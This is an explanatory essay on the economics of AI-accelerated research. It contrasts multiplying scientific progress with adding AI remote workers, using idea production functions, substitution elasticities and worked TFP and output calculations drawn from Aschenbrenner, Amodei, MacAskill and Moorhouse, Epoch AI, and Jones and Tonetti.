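# Science at 10, 100 or 1000 times its present speed: what it would mean, and how it differs from adding remote workers

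## What can be multiplied when research speeds up

Forecasts of AI's effects on the economy tend to take one of two forms. In one, AI systems fill existing jobs, so a firm that employs accountants, programmers and customer-service staff takes on thousands of AI workers who do the same things faster and for less money. In the other, AI systems do research, and science and technology advance as far in one year as they used to in ten, a hundred or a thousand. The same AI systems might do both, and people often conflate the two, but their consequences differ. The claim that "science will go ten times faster" is also unclear unless the speaker says what is multiplied by ten.

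### Where the two pictures come from

The phrase "drop-in remote worker" comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner (2024) imagined an AI agent that joins a company, is onboarded like any new hire, messages its colleagues, uses the company's software and spends weeks finishing a large project alone. Such agents could do basically every remote job. He also thought firms would find them easy to adopt because they could fill existing roles, whereas weaker AI tools require firms to change how they work.

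A much-quoted source for the idea of compressed science is *The Gentle Singularity*, a June 2025 blog post by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Altman wrote that progress would clearly move at another pace if people could do "a decade's worth of research in a year, or a month". The claim is weaker in context than when quoted alone, because it is conditional and the lines just before it are about using AI to speed up AI research, with better algorithms and new kinds of computing hardware as the hoped-for results. Fortune (2025) also read the passage as a remark about AI researchers using AI to build more capable AI. Altman also speculates about physics and space colonies in the 2030s, but he gives no multiplier for them.

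Aschenbrenner's essay describes both faster science and added workers. Aschenbrenner expected hundreds of millions of AI systems to compress a decade of progress in AI algorithms into a year or less, and their successors to do a century of research and development in all fields within years. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse (2025), links the two more plainly, because it measures AI research effort as the number of remote human researchers who would make an equal contribution. By this measure, an AI researcher is an AI remote worker whose job is special because of what it produces.

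### Four things that "ten times" can mean

Research effort is the work that people or AI put into research, adjusted for quality and speed. Findings are what research produces directly, such as papers, proofs, designs and candidate drugs. The rate of technological progress is how quickly an economy gets better at turning labour and equipment into useful things. Economic output is the quantity of useful things the economy produces.

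A drug company could make ten times as many findings without producing ten times as many cures. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that its chemists find 100 candidate drugs a year, that it can put 20 of them through human trials, and that two turn out to work. AI then raises the number of candidates to 1,000. The company can still test only 20, because trials depend on hospitals, patients and money. It can choose its 20 from a longer list, and if the better choice doubles the success rate, it gets four cures a year instead of two. The cures also don't arrive much sooner. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic and trained as a biologist, points out in *Machines of Loving Grace* that experiments on animals can take months and those on people often take years. He counts the fixed speed of cells and animals among the things that more intelligence may be unable to change.

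Economic output may not grow in proportion to scientific progress. A cure for a disease of old age may give patients many good years but add very little to the goods and services sold. A post on the economics blog Conversable Economist, *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), distinguishes such benefits from economic growth, pairing a forecast of modest effects on total growth with the hope that AI will help researchers make faster progress against diseases such as cancer.

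Enthusiasts' forecasts contain gaps just as wide. Aschenbrenner supposed that AI would raise research effort on algorithms about a millionfold, from a few hundred people at a leading laboratory to 100 million AI researchers working faster than any human. He expected this to make progress in algorithms ten times faster. He called that conservative, but he did not expect more, mainly because the AI researchers would have to share limited computing power for their experiments. The millionfold and tenfold figures therefore belong to the same forecast. For the whole economy, Aschenbrenner mentioned growth of 30% a year or more, against about 2% now. That would multiply the growth rate by fifteen, but output would still take between two and three years to double.

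Amodei estimates that biology gets about one major new tool or technique a year, such as gene editing or genome sequencing, and that these drive more than half of all progress in the field. He argues that more and better researchers could make such discoveries ten times as often. He therefore expects AI to compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten. This prediction also depends on progress in the rest of biology and medicine following from those discoveries at roughly the same pace, which a reader could doubt even while accepting the tenfold rise in discoveries.

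A single multiplier for science also averages over fields that would speed up by very different amounts. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the largest gains where researchers can advance by reasoning or simulation, as in mathematics and computer science, and smaller gains where experiments are slow or expensive, as in particle physics and drug development.

### Reached within a year, or lasting for a year

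"Ten times faster within a year" could mean that research takes a year to reach ten times its old pace and then stays there, or that it runs at ten times its old pace for one year and then drops back.

If research runs at ten times its old pace for one year and then returns to that pace, a decade brings the progress that would otherwise have taken 19 years, ten from the fast year and nine from the ordinary ones. If the pace instead climbs steadily to ten times over the first year and stays there, the decade brings about 95 years' worth.

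Altman's sentence leaves open both this and the size of the multiplier, since a decade of research in a year is a tenfold pace and a decade in a month is a 120-fold one. MacAskill and Moorhouse are clearer. They write of "a century in a decade", which is a sustained tenfold pace. Aschenbrenner had a surge in mind. He sketched a run-up in which AI speeds up AI research 1.5 to 2 times in 2026 or 2027, three times a year later and ten times a year after that, and he granted that the burst that followed might not sustain itself.

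In his essay, Amodei is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years, but is "very skeptical that we can get 100 years in 1 year". A thousand years of progress in ten years averages 100 years per year, so his doubt must be about reaching that pace at the start. He expects shortages of data, equipment and experimental time to hold AI back heavily at first, and AI to find ways round many of them later.

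### Output, technology and ideas

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of the final goods and services an economy produces in a year; a $30 haircut adds $30. Capital is the stock of equipment and buildings used to produce things, such as a baker's oven. Total factor productivity (TFP) is the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital, and economists use it to measure the level of technology. If a baker finds a better method and makes 10% more bread in the same working day with the same oven, the bakery's TFP has risen by 10%. Extra bread from a second oven doesn't count as a rise in TFP, because the oven is additional capital.

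Output per hour of work can rise because total factor productivity (TFP) rises or because each worker has more equipment, which is called capital deepening. In the United States, output per hour rose by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022, according to official figures in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, an analysis by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI. TFP rose by only about 0.8% a year, and capital deepening accounted for around half of the rise in output per hour. TFP is only a rough measure of what research achieves, since better management and practice on the job raise it too.

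Ideas are nonrival, meaning that one person's use of an idea leaves just as much of it for everyone else. A million bakers can follow the same recipe at the same time, although each needs their own oven space. An extra worker therefore adds roughly one worker's output, while a new design can raise the output of everyone who can use it.

To connect research effort with technology, economists use an idea production function. In its usual form it reads

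growth of A = constant × S^λ × A^(−β)

where A is the level of technology (TFP), "growth" means the percentage rise per year, and S is research effort.

The parallelisation parameter λ (lambda) measures how growth responds when more researchers work at the same time. If λ is 1, ten times the researchers give ten times the growth. If λ is 0.5, they give only about 3.2 times the growth (the square root of ten), because many of them duplicate each other's work or get in each other's way. The difficulty parameter β (beta) measures how much harder ideas become to find as technology advances. If β is 2, the same researchers can achieve only a quarter of the growth after technology doubles.

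The returns to research, r, equal λ divided by β. This is the percentage by which technology eventually rises when research effort rises permanently by 1%. If λ = 1 and β = 2, r is 0.5. These values were chosen for easy arithmetic, and the true ones are disputed. With these values, if research effort grows by 4% a year, technology grows by 2% a year in the long run. If research effort then jumps tenfold and keeps growing at 4% a year, technology growth rises immediately from 2% to 20% a year. Because each advance makes the next one harder, growth falls to about 5% after ten years and eventually returns to 2%. Technology ends up about 3.2 times higher than it would have been without the jump.

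Economists call such a one-time rise to a higher path a level effect, and a lasting rise in the growth rate itself a growth effect. A level effect can be large and long-lasting. Aschenbrenner, who used to do economic research on such models, says that if a country raised its spending on science from 1% to 20% of GDP, growth would eventually return to its old rate, but only after decades of much faster growth.

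### Left shoes and right shoes

The equation's only input is research effort, but research also needs other inputs, such as a laboratory for a chemist or computing power for an AI researcher. The millionfold effort and tenfold progress in Aschenbrenner's forecast would imply a λ of about one sixth if duplicated work were the only obstacle, but the obstacle he had in mind was computing power, which the equation leaves out. Adding a second input to the equation requires knowing how well plenty of one input makes up for a shortage of the other, which economists call the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma).

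Left and right shoes are the extreme case. Ten left shoes and ten right shoes make ten pairs, and so do a thousand left shoes and ten right ones. Here σ is zero. At the other extreme are black shoelaces from two different factories, where a lace from one replaces a lace from the other perfectly and σ is infinite. Most pairs of inputs lie somewhere between, and the value that matters is 1. The standard formula for two inputs, X and Y, of equal importance is

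output = (½ × X^ρ + ½ × Y^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

If Y stays fixed at 1 and X rises from 1, output rises as follows.

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | X times 10 | X times 100 | X times 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (left and right shoes) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 3.7 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 |
| Infinite (identical shoelaces) | 5.5 | 50.5 | 500.5 |

If the elasticity of substitution is 0.7, which Epoch AI quotes as an estimate for labour and capital in US manufacturing, output in this example never exceeds about five times its starting level, however much X increases. At 1 or above, output has no ceiling. A tenfold rise in X has a rather similar effect at 0.7 and at 1, so we may learn little from modest speed-ups about what a thousandfold one would do.

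The same reasoning applies to tasks. A weak link is a necessary task that nobody has sped up and that therefore limits the whole process. The growth model in *Past Automation and Future AI* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) represents weak links by a σ between tasks that is below 1. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) notes that a desktop computer today gives its owner 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, yet nobody has become 100 million times more productive. A person still has to decide which matrix is worth inverting, even though the computer can invert it almost instantly.

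### Three views of what would follow

MacAskill and Moorhouse, like Aschenbrenner, think AI that does research would drive the acceleration, producing a century of technological progress in a decade or less. Epoch AI expects most of the gain to come from AI that does ordinary work throughout the economy, and only a minor part from formal research. Jones thinks AI may well raise growth eventually, but that the gains will come slowly as long as important tasks still depend on people.

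## How far one year at 10, 100 or 1000 times would carry technology

Total factor productivity (TFP) in the United States has grown by roughly 1% a year over the last half century, according to *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2021). The calculations below start from that rate to illustrate what a year at 10, 100 or 1,000 times would do, and are not forecasts. The results depend heavily on whether AI multiplies the rate of progress itself or only the research effort behind it.

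### Multiplying the rate of progress

If TFP grows ten times as fast as usual for a year, it ends the year about 1.1 times as high as it started. At a hundred times the usual rate it ends about 2.7 times as high, and at a thousand times about 22,000 times as high. (Growth compounds continuously here, so the factors are e^0.1, e^1 and e^10, with e about 2.718.)

Unlike the tenfold and hundredfold results, the thousandfold result is unimaginable. A baker who makes 200 loaves a day would make 4.4 million in the same hours with the same oven. There is also no thousand-year period of 1% growth in history to compare it with. Philippon (2022) finds in *Additive Growth* that output per person in Britain only began to grow sometime between 1650 and 1700.

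Each percent of growth takes more research effort than the last. MacAskill and Moorhouse quote a difficulty parameter β of 3.1 for the US economy from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020). At that value, research effort has to rise in proportion to A^3.1, where A is total factor productivity (TFP), to hold the growth rate steady. If researchers start the year with enough effort for growth at 10 times the present rate, they need 36% more by the end of the year to sustain it. At 100 times the present rate, they need 22 times their starting effort by the end of the year, and at 1000 times, they need 29 trillion times as much.

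Philippon also doubts that technology compounds. He finds that US TFP since 1947 has risen by about the same absolute amount each year, roughly 2.5% of its 1947 level, so its percentage growth rate has kept falling. When he fitted a straight line and a compounding curve to the data up to 1983, the straight line forecast the next 36 years much better. If each year of progress adds 1% of today's level, then 10, 100 and 1,000 years of progress raise TFP to 1.1, 2 and 11 times today's level. Compounding growth would give almost the same result for a year at 10 times speed, but at 1,000 times speed it would raise TFP by a factor of 22,000 instead of 11.

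Philippon also finds breaks in the straight line around 1830 and 1930, after which the yearly steps became larger. He links such breaks to technologies with uses everywhere, such as electricity. AI might cause another. What's New Under the Sun's *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, a research review, notes that people are used to steady percentage gains, and that keeping those gains going has taken more and more researchers, whatever the true shape of the curve.

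### Multiplying research effort

Suppose instead that AI multiplies research effort for a year and the rate of progress is whatever results. Set the parallelisation parameter λ to 1, so that extra researchers never get in each other's way, and keep β at 3.1. Measure technology so that A is 1 at the start, and write g for the starting growth rate (0.01) and m for the multiplier. The idea production function then becomes

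growth of A = m × g × A^(−β)

At first, growth is simply m times its old rate. It falls as A rises. Since the growth of A is its yearly change divided by A, multiplying both sides by A^β gives

A^(β−1) × (yearly change in A) = m × g

The left-hand side is the yearly change in A^β, divided by β. So A^β goes up by the same amount, β × m × g, in every year that the higher effort lasts. It starts at 1, and after one year

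A = (1 + β × m × g)^(1/β)

With 1,000 times the effort, β × m × g is 3.1 × 1,000 × 0.01, or 31. A^3.1 is then 1 + 31, or 32, so A is 3.06. At 1% growth a year, TFP would take 112 years to rise that far.

| | Effort × 10 | Effort × 100 | Effort × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFP after one year, as a multiple of its starting level | 1.09 | 1.58 | 3.06 |
| Years of progress in that year | 9 | 46 | 112 |
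| Yearly TFP growth if effort then drops back to normal | 0.76% | 0.24% | 0.03% |
| Years of progress in the first ten years if the higher effort lasts | 49 | 117 | 190 |
| Eventual TFP if the higher effort lasts for good, as a multiple of the old path | 2.1 | 4.4 | 9.3 |

Ten times the effort gives nearly ten years of progress, since a year isn't long enough for researchers to get through many of the easier ideas. A thousand times the effort gives only 112 years of progress. Most of the slowdown comes early. Half of that progress arrives in the first eight weeks, and by the end of the year TFP is growing at 31% a year, not much faster than the 24% it would reach with a hundred times the effort.

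These results are on the high side. MacAskill and Moorhouse prefer a λ of ¾, under which a hundredfold effort speeds up research only about thirtyfold. With that value and its matching β of 2.4, the year at 1000 times brings about 69 years of progress instead of 112. The results also hold only if laboratories, equipment and experiments keep up with the researchers.

### After the year is over

If research effort drops back to normal, progress becomes slower than it was before the speed-up. After a year at 1000 times, TFP grows by only 0.03% a year, because researchers have already found the easier ideas. Without the speed-up, they would have reached the same problems after 112 years. Research effort has to grow by 3.1% a year to sustain TFP growth of 1%, so by then there would have been 32 times as many researchers. With only the normal number working on those problems, TFP grows 1/32 as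 fast as before the speed-up.

Growth recovers as the research workforce expands, but it takes about 36 years to return to half its old rate after a year at 100 times the present speed, and about 111 years after a year at 1000 times. In this model the burst leaves no permanent gain. It brings forward discoveries that people would have made anyway, and a world that never had the burst slowly catches up. A century after a year at 1000 times, technology is still about 30% ahead of where it would have been.

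If the higher effort is permanent, technology ends up at a higher level, but its growth eventually returns to 1% a year. Jones shows that, in the long run, technology is proportional to research effort raised to the power of the returns to research, which are about 0.32 here. Ten times the effort therefore makes technology 2.1 times as advanced as it would otherwise have been, and a thousand times makes it 9.3 times as advanced.

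Jones also gives a formula for how long growth takes to fall halfway back to its long-run rate. By this formula, it would take about three years after a tenfold rise in effort, four months after a hundredfold rise and twelve days after a thousandfold rise. In the thousandfold case, growth would start at 1,000% a year and still be about 500% a year after the twelve days.

Level effects like this one can be large. In Jones's accounts for the United States, they produced most of the growth in income per person since 1950. That income grew by about 2% a year, and population growth, the one lasting source of growth in his model, supplied only 0.3 percentage points of that. Nearly all the rest came from changes that can't go on for ever, such as longer schooling and a rising share of people doing research.

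The table's ten-year row shows that if research effort jumps a hundredfold and then keeps growing at its old rate, the first decade brings 117 years of progress, slightly more than "a century in a decade". MacAskill and Moorhouse use a less favorable λ and assume that effort climbs through the decade instead of jumping at the start. They calculate that it must rise about 600-fold by the end to produce a century of progress. Either way, sustaining a tenfold pace for a decade takes far more than ten times the research effort.

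### What a decade and a century contained

US history gives a rough sense of the size of these gains. By Philippon's figures, US TFP in 2020 was about three times its 1947 level. The thousandfold year would therefore match all the growth between those years, when TFP grew faster on average than the 1% a year assumed here. On his linear trend, the hundredfold year, which raises TFP by a factor of 1.58, would match the gains from about 1980 to 2020, and the tenfold year would match those from about 2011 to 2020.

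TFP leaves out a lot of what people mean by progress, however. An atomic bomb doesn't help anyone make more bread.

What ten years of progress brings varies from decade to decade. Between 1935 and 1945, penicillin went from a laboratory curiosity to a mass-produced drug, physicists discovered nuclear fission and built the first reactor and atomic bombs, and engineers built the first electronic computers. That was a decade of war and emergency spending, and most decades produce fewer such advances. In the late twentieth century, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, which made it about 32 times larger after an ordinary decade. The price of solar panels has fallen more than 200-fold since 1976, an average of roughly threefold per decade.

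As an example of a century's progress, MacAskill and Moorhouse list what people discovered and built between 1925 and 2025. In medicine, the list includes penicillin, oral contraceptives, the structure of DNA and genetic engineering. In energy, it includes offshore drilling, national electricity grids, nuclear power and solar power. The computing entries include the basic theory of computation, digital computers, mobile phones, the internet and deep learning. The weapons include assault rifles, jet aircraft, stealth technology, drones and the atomic bomb.

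They then ask the reader to imagine all of it happening in the ten years after 1925. The first non-stop flight across the Pacific takes place in late 1925 and the first moon landing in mid-1929. The number of transistors on a chip grows a millionfold in four years. By the same conversion, Alexander Fleming discovers penicillin in May 1925, Francis Crick and James Watson publish the structure of DNA in the autumn of 1927, and the contraceptive pill goes on sale in the United States the following summer.

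Nuclear weapons are the unsettling part of this timeline, in which events happen at 10 times their real speed. About 200 days pass between the discovery of fission and the first test of an atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, and the first bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, thought that if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would have chosen a different and much riskier course.

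The thought experiment is frightening because people would not have sped up along with technology. If everything had sped up together, including people's thinking, the same events would have followed in the same order and nobody would have noticed. MacAskill and Moorhouse offer an equivalent version in which technology advances at its historical pace but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

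MacAskill and Moorhouse stop at a tenfold pace, but the same dates can be compressed further. At a hundredfold pace, the century fits into one year, with about 20 days between the discovery of fission and the first bomb test. At a thousandfold pace, the century takes five weeks and the gap between fission and the bomb test is two days. These are multiples of the rate of progress, however, and by the calculation above, fitting a century into one year takes roughly a thousandfold increase in research effort. A thousandfold pace sustained for a year would produce a thousand years of discoveries. To suggest what that might include, they look back over the last millennium, which brought the printing press, calculus, the steam engine, the theory of evolution and the scientific method.

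### Why one multiplier hides so much

The compressed century moves every field forward at the same speed, which no real acceleration would do. Even an equal rise in effort would have very different results in different fields. An earlier draft of *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* estimates β separately for several technologies. For computer chips, where the number of transistors grew by 35% a year, β is only 0.2. For corn, where the draft's figures imply that yields grew by about 1.4% a year, one of the draft's two estimates of β is 7.2.

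With those numbers, the formula predicts that one year of tenfold effort would raise the number of transistors on a chip 14-fold and corn yields by 10%. At each field's usual pace, that would take between seven and eight years for chips and seven for corn. Seven years of progress in every field would therefore improve computers far more than harvests.

Difficulty can also change over time within a field. The same draft finds that cancer research, measured by years of life saved, became more productive between 1975 and the mid-1980s and less productive afterwards, a change that a single β for medicine would not capture.

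AI wouldn't multiply effort equally across fields. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that this supports their view, because overall progress is an average and slow fields don't hold it down to their own speed. Even with no progress in medicine or particle physics, the world could get a century's worth of progress in a decade if mathematics, computer science and computational biology advanced far enough.

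If nine fields out of ten keep their old pace and the tenth runs at 91 times its old pace, the average speedup is ten. But if medicine is one of the nine, a patient waiting for a cure gets no benefit from the speedup, and someone who hears "a hundred years of progress in ten" will probably expect a hundred years of progress in medicine too. The average also depends on how much each field counts, and there is no agreed way to weigh a theorem against a vaccine. Total factor productivity (TFP) in effect weights advances by what they add to production, so a great decade for pure mathematics might hardly show up in it.

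Even within a single field, greatly speeding up one kind of finding may not speed up the whole field to match. AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins, which MacAskill and Moorhouse reckon would in some ways have taken experimenters millions of researcher-years. Medicine as a whole has not sped up nearly as much, because a protein's structure is only one of many things a drug developer needs to know.

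Solar power raises a different problem, because its progress may have depended on production as well as research. The price of panels fell more than 200-fold while total installed capacity rose more than 100,000-fold, and MacAskill and Moorhouse treat the fall in price as an example of how mass-produced goods get cheaper each time cumulative production doubles. To the extent that manufacturers learned to make cheap panels by making many of them, faster research alone would not have compressed those five decades into five years. Someone would also have had to build the factories and find buyers ten times as fast.

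## How more workers raise output and how new discoveries do

An imaginary economy with a single equation is enough to compare what extra workers do with what a discovery does. Its output is

Y = A × K^0.4 × L^0.6

where Y is output, A is the level of technology (TFP), K is capital and L is labour. A 1% rise in labour raises output by about 0.6%, and a 1% rise in capital raises it by about 0.4%. If employers pay each worker what one more worker would add, 0.6 is also the share of income that goes to labour, which is close to the real share in the United States. The first results below are simple arithmetic from this equation. They show how the mechanisms work and are not estimates of what AI will do.

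### Ten times the labour or twice the technology

Suppose AI workers can do every job and increase the workforce tenfold. With the same buildings and equipment, output rises only about fourfold (10^0.6 is 3.98), because ten times as many workers share each oven and lorry.

AI remote workers can't do every job, though. The economists Dingel and Neiman estimated that people could do 37% of US jobs entirely from home, and that these jobs pay about 46% of all wages. Epoch AI's *consequences of automating remote work* cites this result and adds its own estimate that people can do 34% of job tasks remotely, based on an AI model's labelling of tasks in a government database of occupations. If half of all labour happens at a computer (a slightly generous round figure), the equation has two kinds of labour, each with an exponent of 0.3. Ten times the computer work then gives only about twice the output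 (10^0.3 is 2.0).

Doubling A immediately doubles what the same people and equipment produce. If the economy keeps saving the same share of its output, it can also invest twice as much. Capital then builds up, probably over decades, until it is back to its old ratio to output. By then output is about 3.2 times its starting level (2^(1/0.6)).

Extra workers attract extra capital too, as the table shows. All figures are multiples of the starting level.

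| | Output at once | Output once capital has adjusted | Pay for computer work at once | Pay for other work at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All labour × 10 | 4.0 | 10 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Computer work × 10 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| Technology × 2 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Multiplying computer work by ten and doubling technology would each have nearly the same effect on output, both immediately and in the long run. A statistician could not tell from GDP alone which had happened, but could tell from pay. Doubling technology doubles everyone's pay, while a tenfold rise in computer work doubles the pay of nurses and builders but cuts the pay of people who work at computers to a fifth of its earlier level, because ten times as many workers share twice as much income.

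### When plenty of one task can't make up for another

The equation assumes an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 1. This implies that adding AI accountants could raise output without limit even if the number of nurses never changed, which is hard to believe.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, drop this assumption. They ask what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at some set of tasks while everything else in the economy, including the technology for other tasks, stayed as it is. If those tasks account for a share s of GDP, and σ is below 1, output rises by a factor of

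(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

When tasks can't easily replace one another, buyers spend the most on whatever is scarce. If a group of tasks accounts for a large share of GDP, removing the shortage would therefore raise output a lot. Software accounts for about 2% of US GDP. Infinitely productive software would raise GDP by about 2% if σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is 0.5, and by less than 1% if σ is 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer.

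Jones and Tonetti then apply the formula to all cognitive work, meaning anything a remote worker could do at a computer. Workers receive about two thirds of GDP, and they assume that half of this pays for cognitive work, so s is a third. GDP then rises by 19% if σ is 0.3 (the paper prints 18%), by 50% if σ is 0.5, and to 3.4 times its original level if σ is 0.75.

At a low σ, the assumption of infinite productivity hardly affects the result. If cognitive output rose only tenfold, the same model would give a gain of 18.9% instead of 19.0% at a σ of 0.3, and 43% instead of 50% at 0.5. At a σ of 0.75 it would give 80%, well short of the gain from infinite productivity. So if Jones and Tonetti are right about σ, a tenfold increase in cognitive work would bring almost all of the benefit, and a thousandfold increase would add little more.

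The assumption that nothing else changes does matter, because it leaves half the workforce idle once AI takes over all the cognitive work. If those workers moved to the jobs that people still did, the number of workers in those jobs would double. The table extends the calculation to this case. Only the first column of results comes from Jones and Tonetti.

| σ | Freed workers stay idle | Freed workers join the remaining human tasks | Upper limit |
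|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.19 | 1.48 | 1.78 |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 2.00 | 2.25 |
| 0.75 | 3.4 | 4.7 | 5.1 |

The last column shows the result if the freed workers, who earned a third of all income, can raise the output of every remaining task by half. The exponent in the formula then becomes 1/(1 − σ), as it does in Jones and Tonetti's appendix when a given workforce concentrates on fewer tasks. This is an upper limit for a given stock of capital, because it requires people to be as useful as machines at tasks that machines do now. It also assumes that accountants can immediately become nurses or electricians. Even so, 78% is about four times the original figure, so what happens to displaced workers matters as much as what the AI does.

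### How far remote work can replace other work

Most of the spread in these results comes from σ, the elasticity between tasks, which nobody has measured directly. Jones and Tonetti treat estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour as upper limits on it. They cite a literature review that puts the capital-labour elasticity at 0.3 on average and two other recent studies that put it between 0.4 and 0.7. When wages rise, firms can automate more tasks as well as change the mix of tasks, which makes capital and labour look more interchangeable than the tasks are.

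Their other evidence is the share of US business income that goes to computers. It rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0%, even though computing power became vastly more plentiful throughout. If computing could easily replace other things, firms would have spent a growing share of their income on it. This is decent evidence about computers as firms have used them so far, but weaker evidence about AI that can do a whole job, since such a system could replace workers where a spreadsheet couldn't.

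Epoch AI reaches a far larger number, mainly by choosing a far larger σ. It considers a hundredfold to thousandfold increase in remote workers, with half of the displaced people moving to other work. GDP about doubles if σ is 0.5, which agrees well with the table above, and grows more than tenfold if σ is 10. Epoch AI thinks the second case is more likely, partly because of evidence from the pandemic. Roughly a third of US workers switched to working from home in 2020, yet GDP fell only about 9% between the end of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020, and part of that fall came from people who had stopped working altogether. Epoch AI also cites the elasticity between skilled and unskilled labour, which may be around 4 after correcting for publication bias.

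The pandemic is weak support for a σ of 10. The jobs that moved home were the ones that people could most easily do there, and an accountant working from home is little evidence about whether more accountants could make up for a shortage of bricklayers. Epoch AI concedes that the data could mean only that many jobs could already be done remotely. Even if σ is high for small changes, it may not stay high through a thousandfold one. Firms would first use cheap remote work where it easily replaces other work, which would leave only the uses where it doesn't. A σ of 0.5 may well be too low, but there is no good reason to hold it at 10 over that whole range.

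Research can raise output past the limit on extra remote workers because it can improve the tasks they can't do. Jones and Tonetti's 19% figure rests on their assumption that technology for those tasks stays the same. A wall panel that two builders can fit in a morning, for example, would make building work less scarce, which adding any number of AI accountants would not. If a discovery doubled productivity in every task, as doubling A does in the small economy, output would double whatever the value of σ. Few discoveries improve every task equally, and one that improved only software would face the same 2% ceiling as an infinite supply of programmers. The gain from research therefore depends on which tasks it improves, and improving scarce physical work would add much more to output than further improving plentiful cognitive work.

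### How workers and discoveries differ

Labour is rival and ideas are nonrival. If the small economy doubles its capital and its labour, output doubles. If it doubles A as well, output quadruples. An AI worker's labour is also rival. Its developer can copy the software for almost nothing, but each copy needs a computer to run on, and a processor that is checking one firm's accounts isn't free to check another's. Giving a million firms an AI accountant therefore takes enough computing power for a million accountants, whereas all of those firms could use a single discovery of a better accounting method.

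Extra workers also mostly produce more of what already exists. A hospital in 1925 with ten times as many nurses would have cared for its patients better, but it would still have had no penicillin. The small economy can't show this difference because it has only one good. Jones and Tonetti's model doesn't include new goods either. It has a fixed list of tasks, and an invention is a new procedure for one of them. Farmers, for example, till the soil by hand, then with an ox and plough, then with a satellite-guided tractor. Jones and Tonetti chose this approach partly because, in a model where every task is essential, adding a task adds another possible weak link and could lower output. They also tried a version with new varieties of goods, and found it much more complicated, with predictions that were similar in many respects. That is a fair reason to keep the model simple, but treating penicillin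 as a better procedure for nursing may miss much of its value to someone with an infection.

The gains also differ in what it takes to keep them. When an economy stops adding AI workers, output stops growing, and it stays at its new level only while somebody pays for the chips and electricity. If a legal ban or an attack on data centres removed the tenfold computer workforce, output would fall back to its old level, apart from the effect of any capital built in the meantime. If the laboratories closed after doubling A, growth would stop too, but output would stay doubled. Keeping that gain still takes some work, since people have to learn the new knowledge and somebody has to maintain the machines that use it. An advance that only AI systems understood well enough to use could be lost if those systems disappeared.

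Employers pay for workers and get most of what those workers produce. A firm that hires an AI accountant gets its accounts done, and its customers may benefit from lower prices, but its competitors gain nothing. A firm that discovers a better battery profits from it for a while. Then other firms study the battery, improve on it and copy it when the patent expires, and most of the benefit goes to people who paid nothing for the research. Firms therefore have too little reason to do research, and they may put their AI workers into ordinary jobs first, even where they would do more good in a laboratory.

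### Both mechanisms in one model

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), from the Anthropic Institute, compares the two mechanisms. Jones also wrote with Tonetti, so the paper isn't an independent check on their approach. It covers three scenarios for the US economy up to 2030, without assigning them probabilities. In the most extreme, AI performs 30% of the economy's tasks by 2030, or about half of what people in cognitive jobs do now, and more than doubles productivity on each. It does nine tenths of this work on its own and the rest alongside a person.

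GDP in that scenario is 32% higher in 2030 than it would have been without AI. Wages follow the pattern of the small economy, ending up 11.5% lower in cognitive jobs and 34% higher in other jobs than they would have been without AI. Nearly 18% of cognitive workers are unemployed, because they can't move into other jobs as quickly as AI displaces them. The upper limit in the table above doesn't account for this unemployment.

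New ideas account for very little of the gain in this model. The stock of ideas, the part of technology that research produces, is only 0.6% higher than it would have been without AI, while measured TFP is 13.4% higher. Almost all of the rise in TFP comes from AI doing existing tasks more cheaply, which counts as getting more output from the same inputs. So although economists use TFP to measure technology, a jump in TFP wouldn't by itself show that discovery had sped up.

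The 0.6% follows from how the model treats research. The economy spends a set share of GDP on it, 3.5% in 2024 and slowly rising, so a GDP that is 32% larger pays for 32% more research. The stock of ideas then grows by 2.02% a year instead of 1.67%, which makes little difference over a few years. The same increase in research would eventually raise the stock of ideas by about 10%, but that would take decades. The model does not include a disproportionate shift of AI workers into research, which is what people who expect a great acceleration of science have in mind.

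### Where the distinction weakens

An AI system that can do a whole computer job can also do the computer part of a researcher's job, so whether it adds labour or technology depends on which work its owner gives it. Suppose that 1% of an economy's workers do research, and that the economy gains one AI worker for every human worker. If the AI workers spread across jobs as people do, labour doubles and output in the small economy immediately rises by 52%. If they all go into research, research effort rises about a hundredfold. With λ at 1 and β at 3.1, as in the earlier calculation, technology and output are 58% higher after one year, and output rises further as capital adjusts.

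With the less favourable values of λ = ¾ and β = 2.4, technology rises by 27% in the first year and takes a little over two years to pass 52%. Either way, the gain from research overtakes the gain from ordinary work fairly soon, and the AI workers could then return to ordinary jobs while the discoveries remain in use. But this is the most favourable case for research. It assumes that AI workers can do all of a researcher's work, though much of it happens at a laboratory bench, and that there is enough equipment for a hundred times as many researchers.

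Ordinary work also produces knowledge. An insurance claims clerk may notice that one question on the form confuses people, and the firm can then rewrite it. Makers of solar panels probably found some of their savings in the same way. AI workers might add more to this kind of learning than people do, because a developer could build one worker's lesson into every copy, while a firm has to train its human staff one by one. Competing firms might not allow their lessons to spread like that, however.

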